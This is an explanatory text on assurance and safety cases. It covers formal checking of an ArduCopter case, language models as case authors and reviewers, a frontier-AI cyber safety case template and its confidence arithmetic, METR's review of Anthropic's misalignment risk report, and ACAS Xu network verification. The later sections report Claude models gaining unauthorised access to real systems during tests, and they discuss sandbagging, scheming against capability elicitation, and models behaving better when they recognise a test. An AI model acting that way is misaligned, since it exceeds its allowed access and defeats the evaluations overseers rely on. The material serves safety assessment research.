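The *not* in this example is default negation. Programmers write classical negation, also called strong negation, with a minus sign, and *−doubt* holds only if the program can derive that the doubt is false. The choice between them decides who has to do the work:

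| State of the case | Rule with *not doubt* | Rule with *−doubt* |
|---|---|---|
| The case neither establishes nor refutes the doubt | conclusion stands | conclusion blocked |
| The case establishes the doubt | conclusion blocked | conclusion blocked |
| The case refutes the doubt | conclusion stands | conclusion stands |

With default negation, a doubt has no effect until a reviewer proves it is justified, whereas with strong negation the developers have to refute it. Murugesan and colleagues' translation scheme puts the minus sign, for strong negation, in front of defeaters, so a claim with a defeater attached presumably stays blocked until the case contains a refutation. This fits the principle that a defeater must itself be defeated. They use default negation to explain why the reasoner could not derive a claim.

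In the ArduCopter translation, strong negation requires developers to refute only the doubts that somebody has recorded as defeaters. A doubt that nobody thought of therefore doesn't block a claim, whichever negation the programmer chooses. Requiring developers to refute every conceivable doubt would be unworkable. *Assurance 2.0* warns that too much caution fills cases with unnecessary evidence and can even lead reviewers to reject good systems.

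### The queries on the ArduCopter case

Murugesan and colleagues defined six kinds of check. They call the most basic one "indefeasibly justified", and it tests whether s(CASP) can derive the top claim with no defeater left unresolved. The other five look for more specific problems:

| Check | Problem it looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Theory application | Someone filled in a reusable argument incorrectly | An environment of the wrong type |
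| Consistency | An object has properties that exclude each other | "Safe" and "hazardous" |
| Adequacy | An object lacks a property that the claim needs | The software lacks the innocuity property |
| Completeness | Some objects of a type lack a property that all should have | The security assessment is not marked as complete |
| Coexistence of theories | Two reusable arguments do not fit together | One covers tests for level C software, the other code coverage for level A |

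The levels in the last row come from DO-178C, an aviation software standard whose strictest level is A. For example, the adequacy rule for a claim that testing met this standard requires that the test cases cover the requirements, that the software passed the tests, and that the tests exercised enough of the code's structure. Once an expert has written such a rule, the computer can apply it to every new version of the case.

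The completeness check treats a missing entry as a failure. If the case doesn't record that the security assessment is complete, the query reports the assessment as incomplete. This closed-world assumption is more reasonable here than it was for the bank's test database, because an assurance case is supposed to contain everything it relies on. Even so, the result shows only a gap in the document, since the team may have finished the assessment without recording it.

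It is unclear how much this helps reviewers. Murugesan and colleagues print sample outputs, at least one of which shows a failure included for illustration. They do not report how many real errors the queries found, how many they missed, or how long the translation took. As evidence of benefit, they mention positive feedback from people who write and evaluate assurance cases.

### Graydon's objection

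Graydon's 2015 paper *Formal Assurance Arguments* surveyed proposals for writing assurance arguments in formal notation. Searches of four digital libraries led to twenty papers. Six claimed or implied that machine checking would justify more confidence in an argument's conclusion, but none of the twenty offered substantial evidence of a benefit. Graydon credited only Rushby with saying openly that the benefit was a hypothesis that needed to be tested by experiment.

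Graydon's argument depends on the distinction between formal and informal fallacies. A formal fallacy is a mistake in the structure of an argument, such as using the conclusion as a premise, and a program can find it without knowing what the words mean. An informal fallacy depends on what the words mean, so if most mistakes in real assurance cases are informal, a proof checker will miss most of them.

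The best data available to Graydon came from Greenwell and colleagues, who had reviewed three safety arguments and found 45 fallacies. None of the seven kinds is strictly formal:

| Kind of fallacy | Instances | How it can survive a proof check |
|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 16 | An author can state as a rule that poor reasons are enough |
| Fallacious use of language | 10 | One symbol can stand for two different things |
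| Omitting key evidence | 5 | The checker does not know which evidence is important |
| Red herring | 5 | An author can write a rule that relies on something irrelevant |
| Hasty generalisation | 4 | The checker cannot tell whether a list covers every real case |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | An author can enter the faulty step as a premise |
| Fallacy of composition | 2 | The checker does not know how parts affect each other in reality |

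As an example of the first kind, an author might add the rule "if the code passed review and unit tests, it meets its deadlines". A proof checker will apply the rule correctly every time, although neither a review nor a unit test shows that software responds fast enough in use.

Graydon illustrated the problem with language using a three-line program about a fictional company, the Desert Bank. The program contains two facts, that the Desert Bank is a bank and that a bank is next to a river, and a rule that if a kind of thing is next to something, so is each member of that kind. It derives that the Desert Bank is next to a river. Each premise is true in some sense, and the derivation contains no mistake, but "bank" means a business in the first fact and a riverside in the second. A person would notice this at once, but the program can't distinguish the two meanings because it uses the same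 symbol, *bank*, for both.

Three arguments are a small sample, and Greenwell and colleagues did not sort the fallacies they found into formal and informal ones. It was Graydon who judged that none was strictly formal. Human reviewers may also overlook formal fallacies. Two reviewers in that research each missed fallacies that the other found, though nobody knows how often people miss formal ones. Still, anyone who recommends formal checking has to show that it finds errors that occur in practice, and the only relevant counts suggest that it does not.

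Graydon also worried that formal notation might cause more mistakes than the proof checker prevents, because it could make the argument harder to understand. Managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors all use assurance cases, and many of them cannot read formal logic.

### How far the ArduCopter queries answer the objection

The ArduCopter translation adds formal entries beside the original sentences and diagram, so a manager can still read the ordinary version. But the two versions may stop matching if somebody edits a sentence without updating the formal entry for its object, property or environment.

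Several of the queries also do more than check a proof. An adequacy rule contains an expert's knowledge of what a type of claim needs, and the query compares the case with the rule. The query could catch an omission of key evidence if the expert had listed that evidence. A completeness query could catch a hasty generalisation by finding the one assessment that lacks a property claimed for all of them. These two kinds of fallacy account for 9 of the 45. Adequacy rules and theory checks might also catch some of the 16 cases of wrong reasons.

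This estimate is generous, because each query works only if someone anticipated the mistake. A rule that no object can be both a company and a strip of land would expose the Desert Bank error only if the author had also recorded that the bank is a company in one premise and land in the other. An author who noticed this would probably have used two different words. A direct test would be to run the queries on the three arguments that Greenwell and colleagues reviewed, but Murugesan and colleagues do not report such a test.

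A human reader still has to decide whether the formal entries match the sentences, whether the documents establish the facts, whether the rules are right, and whether the list of objects is complete. Graydon adds that reviewers must also examine the formal parts of a case. For example, a measured running time may be accurate for a task that nothing interrupts but misleading when a later step uses it for a task that other tasks can interrupt. A reviewer can find this error only by reading the fact and the step together.

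In practice, people do most of this checking without formal tools. In the interviews for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), every participant relied on human review. Twelve (63%) had used defeaters or similar challenges, and five (26%) described checking step by step whether each set of premises supported its conclusion.

### Language models as authors

Since 2023, researchers have tried to reduce the human work by having language models draft or review assurance cases. In an early example by Chen and colleagues, a language model proposed sub-claims and translated sentences into formulas, a person corrected them, and solvers tested whether the sub-claims implied the claim above. The drafts were 50% to 80% similar to cases that people had written. Chen and colleagues also say that their tool quickly found subtle problems that manual inspection typically misses.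 Graydon was looking for this kind of benefit, but establishing it would take a comparison with reviewers who worked on the same cases without the tool.

In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) had a language model search the files of a company that makes a wildfire monitoring system and draft 70 assurance cases. The cases covered seven requirements of the EU Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products. Of the 356 items of evidence in the drafts, 307 (86%) cited a source. Ikhwantri and colleagues say this figure measures whether a reader can trace the evidence, not whether the evidence is correct.

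They also trained a second model to judge whether one statement in a case supports another. It was right 88% of the time on records from an independent auditor, but the test set had at most 30 pairs of statements, so a few different answers would change the figure noticeably. The product's owner rated the plausibility of the words a model highlighted to explain its judgements at about 3 out of 5 on average.

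Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, proposes letting a language model write the draft while a program with fixed rules decides what enters the official record. One rule rejects any claim that is neither linked to evidence from an approved source nor labeled as an assumption for a person to approve. The rule doesn't check whether the evidence is relevant, so it could miss the most common fallacy in the Greenwell review, using the wrong reasons. Moghaddam supports the proposal with worked examples and has not tested it in an experiment.

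### Language models as critics and reviewers

A logic program cannot find doubts that are missing from it, but language models can suggest them as defeaters. It is hard to tell the good suggestions from the bad. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) analysed 171 defeaters that a model had generated for two industrial cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. Two people had scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on how well it explained what the flaw was, where it was and why it was a problem.

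The two often disagreed. Rohlinger and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

*κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)*

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. On the "why" scores for the cruise control system, the raters agreed on 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%. Both gave the top score so often that they would have agreed on 57% by chance, so kappa was slightly negative, at −0.024. The highest kappa on any part of either case was 0.442.

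Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a classifier on defeaters where the raters had agreed. It reached an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 means no errors. Such a classifier is consistent and can save time, but it has learned to reproduce judgements that two people shared. Further evidence about the system would be needed to show who was right where they disagreed.

The largest of these experiments tested models as reviewers of whole cases. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, gave four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) four human-written cases. The models reviewed each case against four criteria, with three styles of prompt and five runs of each combination, producing 960 reviews. One of the researchers rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for how informative, coherent and useful it was.

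DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 1.95 overall when the prompt included step-by-step instructions and an example, while GPT-4o did worst, averaging 3.59 with the simplest prompt. The reviews were more informative than useful. With the better prompts, DeepSeek-R1 scored between 1.1 and 1.4 for informativeness, but around 3 for usefulness on every criterion except syntax, where it scored below 2.

All four models sometimes reported problems that didn't exist, and all of them missed some unsupported claims. In the assurance case for a pain-relief pump, two claims had the label G3. The one about overinfusion had no support, but the one about underinfusion did. Gemini reported both as unsupported. The models also missed some duplicate labels, although they usually found at least half. An ordinary program can find every duplicate label and every claim with nothing beneath it, so this part of a review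 doesn't need a language model.

The models' own ratings of the cases were no more consistent. Their averages were similar, between 2.5 and 3.75 on a scale where 5 means full of errors, but agreement between models on individual ratings was close to chance. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. Even with better models, though, nobody had a full list of the errors in the four cases, so Yu and colleagues could measure how good a review seemed to an expert but not what share of the real problems it found.

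Ten years after the original survey, Graydon returned to the subject with a colleague at NASA. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) found 14 works on language models and assurance cases. Eight included a study of how well the method worked, but Graydon and Lehman judged that none of these studies had demonstrated this. Some tested a model on notation that it could have learned from online manuals. Others tested whether it could reproduce published examples, which may have been in its training data and were much smaller than real cases.

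They also question whether having a model write the draft saves the most important effort, which in their view is the thinking. Supervising a model's draft is a different task from writing one, and there is no data on how well people do it. If models are useful because they have learned common patterns of doubt, a printed checklist of those patterns might help a human reviewer as much.

The same test should apply to people working alone. In a 2025 talk, *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield asked whether AI would produce better ones, and suggested that engineers who now have to justify using AI may one day have to justify not using it.

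### Graydon's five experiments

The 2015 paper ended with designs for five experiments, all of them with volunteers:

- **Finding formal fallacies.** One group reviews an argument for informal fallacies only and another for both kinds. The researchers compare the time taken and count the formal fallacies that people miss.
- **Effort.** Volunteers translate an informal argument into formal notation while the researchers time them.
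- **Readability.** People from the professions that use assurance cases read a formal or an informal version, and the researchers measure speed and comprehension.
- **Reusable patterns.** One group fills in argument templates by hand and reviews the results, while another uses a tool that checks the entries. The researchers compare error rates.
- **Judging evidence.** Assessors decide whether evidence is good enough, with and without formal tools, and the researchers measure how long they take and how far they agree.

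Apparently nobody has published results from any of the five designs, and in 2025 Graydon and Lehman were still calling for experiments on human performance. The agreement scores for defeaters come closest to the last design, since they show how much two assessors can differ. But both assessors worked without a formal tool, so the scores can't be compared with those of assessors who used one.

The first design would be fairly easy to extend to the newer methods. Researchers could plant errors of each of Greenwell's seven kinds in a realistic case, then give it to people working alone, people with ArduCopter-style queries and people with a language model. They would have to hide the planted errors from whoever writes the adequacy rules, since a rule written for a known error is bound to find it.

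## A claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk

DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, sets out how much rigour each level of risk requires. No such standard exists for the most advanced AI models, as Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, so developers must decide for themselves when they have done enough to show that a model is safe to release. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both expressed interest in using safety cases for this.

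*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for a safety case about hacking, with the top claim that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template uses an inability argument, in which the developer argues that the model could not do the harm even without safeguards. In a control argument, the developer would instead argue that safeguards prevent the harm, and in a trustworthiness argument, that the model behaves well even though it could do harm. Goemans and colleagues chose an inability argument because it is the simplest of the three and because developers already rely on it, often without stating it explicitly.

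### From the top claim to a test score

The word "unacceptable" raises the same problem as "fair" did for GPT-5. Goemans and colleagues leave someone outside the safety case to set the threshold, since it depends on weighing risks against benefits. They also describe the threshold in words, because they think nobody can yet reliably measure the risk from frontier AI against a numerical one.

Below the top claim, the template splits cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. The conventional branch runs down to a test result in five steps, and each step needs a side-claim to hold:

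| Claim | Side-claim that links it to the claim below |
|---|---|
| Deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Conventional and novel attacks together cover all attacks |
| The model does not make attackers better at conventional attacks | The developer has picked the right scenarios to assess |
| It cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in attacks on critical national infrastructure | The chosen tasks and pass marks reflect real attacks |
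| It cannot reach the apprentice's level on tasks about finding vulnerabilities | The chosen test set-ups cover the ways an attacker might use the model |
| It cannot reach that level in one particular set-up | The testers drew out the model's full ability |
| In that set-up, it scored no higher than the apprentice baseline | None; the evidence is the test result and a second review of it |

The tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden string, so a program can score them. The bottom claim follows almost directly from the test record, and most of the uncertainty is in the side-claims in the right-hand column. The first is true by definition, because a novel attack is any attack that isn't conventional, but the others need evidence. For example, to show that the pass marks are right, a developer would ideally have non-experts and apprentices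 attempt the tasks without the model, although volunteers in a study may be less determined than criminals.

Goemans and colleagues suggest assessing at least the easiest scenarios, reasoning that a model that can't help with basic attacks is unlikely to be a serious concern in other scenarios. This assumes that a model's skills develop in roughly the same order as a person's. But a model that explains things badly to a novice might still save an expert a lot of time.

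Goemans and colleagues attach defeaters to several steps. Testers under commercial pressure might pick tasks the model does badly on. A hostile state might hold private data on vulnerabilities and use it to train the model to a higher level of capability than the testers reached. The model might also deliberately underperform (sandbagging), though Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for the models of 2024.

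This approach suits weaker models better than the strongest current ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The template concerns how much a model helps a novice, which these incidents don't measure. Still, a developer could hardly base a cyber safety case on inability if its model has broken into real systems, and would need to argue from control or trustworthiness instead.

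### Valid steps and strong evidence

Nobody can test a model on attacks that nobody has thought of, so the novel branch of the template relies on monitoring after release. Barrett and colleagues expanded this branch with invented details to show how to assess confidence in it. One of their claims is that the developer needs at most seven days to detect a novel type of attack and take the model offline. It has three sub-claims:

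- Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day.
- The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection.
- The developer takes the model offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.

The days add up to seven, but the conclusion doesn't follow yet, because time could pass between one step and the next. Barrett and colleagues therefore add a side-claim that the steps follow each other without delay. This makes the step deductive, or valid:

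*(detect ∧ revise ∧ shut down ∧ no delay) → offline within seven days*

A program can confirm that this step is valid, but it would be just as valid if monitoring actually took a month. Support for the premises has to come from the evidence at the bottom of the argument. For the shutdown claim, that evidence is a successful test of the emergency procedure, and a side-claim says the test resembled real conditions. One defeater is evidence that the company would not follow the procedure under pressure, since switching off a product costs money. Someone has to judge how serious that doubt is.

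Under Assurance 2.0, the method behind the drone's case, assessors weigh each item of evidence, and if it is weighty enough, the logic treats the claim above it as true. One obvious measure is P(C|E), the probability of the claim C given the evidence E. But this can be high because people already believed the claim, so Barrett and colleagues also describe measures of how much the evidence changed the probability. Two of them are:

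*Eells: P(C|E) − P(C)*

*Keynes: log( P(C|E) / P(C) )*

Suppose one test report raises an expert's confidence in a claim from 90% to 95%, and another raises it from 30% to 95%. The Eells measure is 0.05 for the first report and 0.65 for the second.

A second piece of evidence helps most when it would be unlikely if the claim were false. Suppose reports from companies' security teams leave an expert 60% sure that monitoring works, and a check of criminal chat groups would give a good result 90% of the time if monitoring works. If the check would also give a good result 80% of the time when monitoring doesn't work, a good result raises the expert's confidence only to 63%. If that 80% were 20% instead, confidence would rise to 87%.

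Experts have to supply all these probabilities. Barrett and colleagues note that Assurance 2.0 has no procedure for producing them and no fixed threshold for "weighty enough", presumably because both depend on the system.

### Why 95% overall needs 99.3% in each part

The seven-day claim depends on seven components. Three are the sub-claims, each with a probability given its evidence. Each of those has a side-claim about its evidence, which makes six, and the seventh is the side-claim that there is no delay. Assurance 2.0 offers two ways to combine them. The product rule multiplies the probabilities:

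*P(C) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇*

The sum of doubts starts from the chance that each component fails, which is 1 − p, and subtracts all these chances from 1. The result is a lower limit:

*P(C) ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − p₇)]*

If all seven probabilities are equal and the overall target is 95%, the product rule requires p⁷ = 0.95, so p is 0.9927. With the sum of doubts, the seven components share a total doubt of 0.05, which leaves about 0.0071 for each, so p is 0.9929. Both come to about 99.3%. Lower confidence in the components has a large effect:

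| Confidence in each of the seven | Product rule | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | at least 30% |
| 95% | 70% | at least 65% |
| 99% | 93% | at least 93% |
| 99.3% | 95% | at least 95% |

Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could be 99.3% sure of claims like these, particularly a forecast of what executives would do in an emergency. With lower illustrative values, including 60%, 90% and 80% for the three sub-claims, the product rule gave 20% confidence in the seven-day claim. The sum of doubts gave zero, because the doubts added up to more than 1. This example is only a fragment of a case, and a case with 70 necessary components would need about 99.93% confidence in each.

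A result of 20% is better read as the chance that this particular argument works than as the chance that the claim is true. Both rules count the claim as failing whenever any component fails, but the claim can be true even then. For example, if detection took two days and the update took four, the developer could still have the model offline within seven. In the terms used for the bank's chatbot, a low number leaves the claim undetermined rather than contradicted.

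The rules also penalise thoroughness. Splitting one step into three smaller, better-justified ones adds components, and every component with any doubt lowers the total. In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors adjust the figures by hand to compensate. Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to compare.

### What independence changes

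The product rule assumes that the components are independent, so that the failure of one doesn't change the probability that another fails. Barrett and colleagues doubt this for their own example, because the same team, budget and research might support monitoring, revision and shutdown. If the budget is too small, all three may fail together.

They list independence as an assumption of the sum of doubts too, but that rule doesn't need it. The chance that at least one component fails can never be greater than the sum of the separate chances, however the failures are related. The two are equal only if no two components can fail together. For seven components at 95% each, the possible range is therefore wide:

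| How failures are related | Chance that all seven hold |
|---|---|
| No two can happen together | 65% |
| Independent | 70% |
| All happen together or not at all | 95% |

Shared causes of failure thus make the product rule too pessimistic when every component is necessary, but too optimistic when a developer offers separate arguments for the same claim and only one has to succeed. Suppose a developer has two arguments that a model can't help novices, one from automated tests and one from an experiment with real novices, and each has an 80% chance of being sound. If they are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so there is a 96% chance that at least one is sound. But both would fail if the model was hiding its abilities. If there is a 10% chance of that, and the arguments are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one is sound falls to about 89%.

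Even so, separate arguments make the target much easier to reach. With two independent arguments of seven components each, 95% confidence overall requires only about 96.4% confidence in each component, which allows about five times as much doubt per component as a single argument does. Barrett and colleagues suggest looking for sub-claims that rely on sufficiently different mechanisms. They also say their 99.3% result applies only to arguments in which every part is necessary.

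They also describe putting a probability inside the claim. A developer could argue that the chance of cyber harm above a given dollar amount is no more than, say, 1%. This is a weaker claim than "no unacceptable risk", and the evidence might support it with more confidence. The 1% describes the risk from the model, whereas the 95% describes how far to trust the argument.

### A panel of language models

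To estimate the probabilities, Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. They used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the experts and told each to answer in one of 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. They stopped when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below ten percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to copies whose answers changed least between rounds.

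The panel forecast the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all about events after the model's training data ended. Its forecasts were better calibrated than those of Metaculus users, meaning that events it rated at 70%, for example, happened closer to 70% of the time. But calibration is only part of forecasting skill. If 40% of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who answers "40%" every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

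The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters, or doubts, in the cyber template was justified. It put seven of them between 62% and 73%, including the doubts that cyber risks may outpace monitoring (71%) and that developers have reasons not to shut a model down (67%). It gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around the fine-tuning meant to reveal its abilities. If these estimates were accurate and the doubts were independent, the chance that none of the eight was justified would be about 0.03%. Barrett and colleagues expected developers to resolve or reduce most of the doubts with further work on the case.

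When Barrett and colleagues repeated the whole procedure ten times, the estimates varied by only four to seven points. They present this consistency as an advantage over human experts, who often disagree. But 50 copies of one model share the same training, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people with different experience. Nobody has established whether the eight defeaters are justified, so these estimates can't be checked against known answers as those for the Metaculus questions could. The narrow band from 62% to 73% may partly reflect the panel's tendency to avoid extreme probabilities, which also appeared on the Metaculus questions. Barrett and colleagues suggest adding human experts to the panel.

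### Doubts about putting numbers on confidence

Graydon questioned the benefits of formal notation in 2015, and raised a similar objection to methods for expressing confidence as a number in a 2016 study with Holloway. According to Barrett and colleagues, the study found that advocates of these methods usually illustrated them with examples and did not test them in controlled experiments or against historical cases. Some methods could produce implausible results. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods needed further validation before anyone recommended them for decisions about critical systems.

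Bloomfield and Rushby replied that Assurance 2.0 should escape this criticism because assessors calculate a number only after judging the argument valid and sound, and because the calculation is conservative. Their first point answers the worry that a good number could hide a bad argument, but the experiments are still missing. They themselves say that the absolute figures mean little and that assessors should use them only for comparisons, such as finding which part of a case most needs work.

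Practitioners also seem unconvinced by numerical methods. Of the 19 interviewed about how they gain confidence in assurance cases, 13 viewed these methods negatively and only one positively. That person had used Bayesian networks, which can represent dependence between claims but need many more probabilities as input.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic mostly expresses likelihood in words rather than percentages. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The argument has eight numbered claims, including that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities (Claim 1) and that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is "very unlikely" (Claim 3). The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that Anthropic's arguments about its other threat models,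 such as biological weapons, are less formal.

Claim 3 has four supporting claims, drawn from experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the training of the current models, and tests of their alignment. Anthropic uses "unlikely" in two of these and only "somewhat unlikely" in the other two. Together they could justify "very unlikely", but only if they are at least partly independent. One possible shared weakness, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its assessment, is that models may recognise a test and behave better during it. The later claims that Anthropic is likely to prevent serious harm also depend partly on Claim 1. If Claim 1 is wrong and models can act without being noticed, monitoring will catch less.

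Anthropic concluded that the risk was low, up from "very low" in its previous report, according to the blog summary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

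These judgements are compatible, because one argument can support a conclusion that another fails to establish. METR in effect accepted that "the risk is low" because the models' capabilities were limited, while finding the case against misalignment inadequate. An argument from limited capabilities gets weaker as models become more capable, so METR's agreement about the models of July 2026 gives little support to the same claim about their successors.

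Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This is a serious criticism, because evidence that would look the same whether or not a claim is true doesn't support the claim. Suppose a reader is 70% sure that the risk is low, and that Anthropic's methods would give the answer "low" 95% of the time if the risk is low and 80% of the time if it isn't. Reading the report should then raise the reader's confidence only to about 73%.

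Anthropic's first search for cybersecurity incidents missed at least one. The company scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, it found a fourth in transcripts that the scan had missed. A broader scan of about 481 million transcripts then found no other case as severe.

METR's agreement is not independent evidence either, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

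METR had access to much more of Anthropic's private data for its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had objected that the equivalent section of the February report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

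Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of verifying such reports is premature, because companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. A claim that a model is below a stated threshold is easier to verify or falsify than "the risk is low", provided the company fixes the threshold and how to measure it in advance. Outsiders could then check whether a model had crossed the threshold without first agreeing on how dangerous it was.

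## Neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance: what a proof covers

For some small neural networks, researchers can write a claim as a formula over the network's inputs and outputs. A program can then prove the claim for every input it covers, or find an input that violates it. The standard early test of this method uses 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Nobody can yet write "the risk is low" as such a formula, so Anthropic and METR had to judge whether it was true.

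ACAS Xu measures the position and motion of a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and gives the drone one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no need to turn), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers first used a lookup table, but it needed over 2 gigabytes of memory, a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Neural networks that approximate the table need less than 3 megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out that a network accepts infinitely many inputs, so even the 1.5 million simulated encounters used in earlier certification work could not rule out faulty behaviour.

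### One property in words and as a formula

Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder in feet (ρ), the angle to the intruder (θ), the intruder's heading relative to the drone's (ψ), and the speeds of the drone and the intruder in feet per second (v_own and v_int). The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks runs. That network scores each advisory, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

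Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. The third is that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the drone, the network will not advise "clear of conflict". As a formula it reads:

*For every input: if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800 and −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 and ψ ≥ 3.10 and v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then some other advisory scores lower than "clear of conflict".*

The angles are in radians, so a ψ of at least 3.10 means the aircraft are flying in almost opposite directions. A solver searches for a counterexample, an input that meets all the conditions but gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score.

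The formula covers far fewer situations than the sentence. It defines "directly ahead" as a region 300 feet deep and about seven degrees wide. At these speeds the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet they would meet in less than a second. A strong turn changes the drone's heading by only three degrees per second, which is too slow to help much. A proof of this property therefore rules out an absurd advisory at the last moment, but it doesn't rule out a missing warning at 5,000 feet or an advisory to turn in the wrong direction.

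### A network small enough to check by hand

Each hidden unit in an ACAS Xu network adds up its weighted inputs and then applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The following invented network has two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and two ReLU units:

*h₁ = ReLU(a − b)*

*h₂ = ReLU(b − a)*

*score = h₁ + h₂*

The claim is that the score never exceeds 1. Testing some inputs supports it (a = 1 and b = 0 give a score of exactly 1), but nobody can test them all.

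Interval propagation handles all the inputs at once by calculating with ranges. Since a − b lies between −1 and 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of h₂, so the score lies between 0 and 2. This doesn't settle the claim, because the range extends above 1. But no input produces a score of 2, since a − b and b − a can't both be positive. Interval propagation loses this connection when it treats h₁ and h₂ separately. Kleene's tables lose a similar connection when they return "unknown" for "p or not p".

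A range like this is called an over-approximation. It contains every score the network can produce, and possibly some that it can't. If the whole range satisfies a claim, the claim is proved. If only part of it does, the claim is undecided, and the usual remedy is to split the inputs into smaller regions and calculate again:

| Region | h₁ | h₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
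| a up to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1.5 |
| a from 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1.5 |
| a up to 0.5, b up to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| a up to 0.5, b from 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| a from 0.5, b up to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| a from 0.5, b from 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 |

Splitting the range of a in half lowers the upper limit on the score to 1.5, which is still too high to prove the claim. Splitting the range of b as well gives four regions that together cover every input, and the score is at most 1 in each, so the claim is proved.

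A program that ran out of time after the first split would have reported "unknown", even though the network's file contains every weight and so no evidence is missing.

To refute the claim "the score never exceeds 0.9", a program has to find an actual input that violates it, such as a = 1 and b = 0, because ranges alone can't refute a claim. Many verification tools therefore search for a counterexample first and calculate ranges only if they don't find one.

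A program can instead split on the ReLU units rather than the inputs. If a is at least b, then h₂ is zero and the score is a − b, which is at most 1. Otherwise h₁ is zero and the score is b − a, which is also at most 1. Two cases are enough here, but each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units, which can give up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so all known methods can take impractically long on the hardest instances.

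### Reluplex and the first proofs

Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, avoids most of this splitting. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving sets of linear inequalities. Reluplex starts from a trial solution in which some units may break the ReLU rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits on a unit only when repeated repairs have failed. Splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

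In a comparison on eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, two general-purpose solvers answered none, two others answered two each, and a commercial optimiser answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, and the slowest query took 93 seconds.

Reluplex checked the ten properties in 171 combinations of property and network. It proved 130, refuted 36 and ran out of time on five. The first property sets a maximum score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower than the drone. Checking it took about 110 hours in total for the 41 networks on which Reluplex finished.

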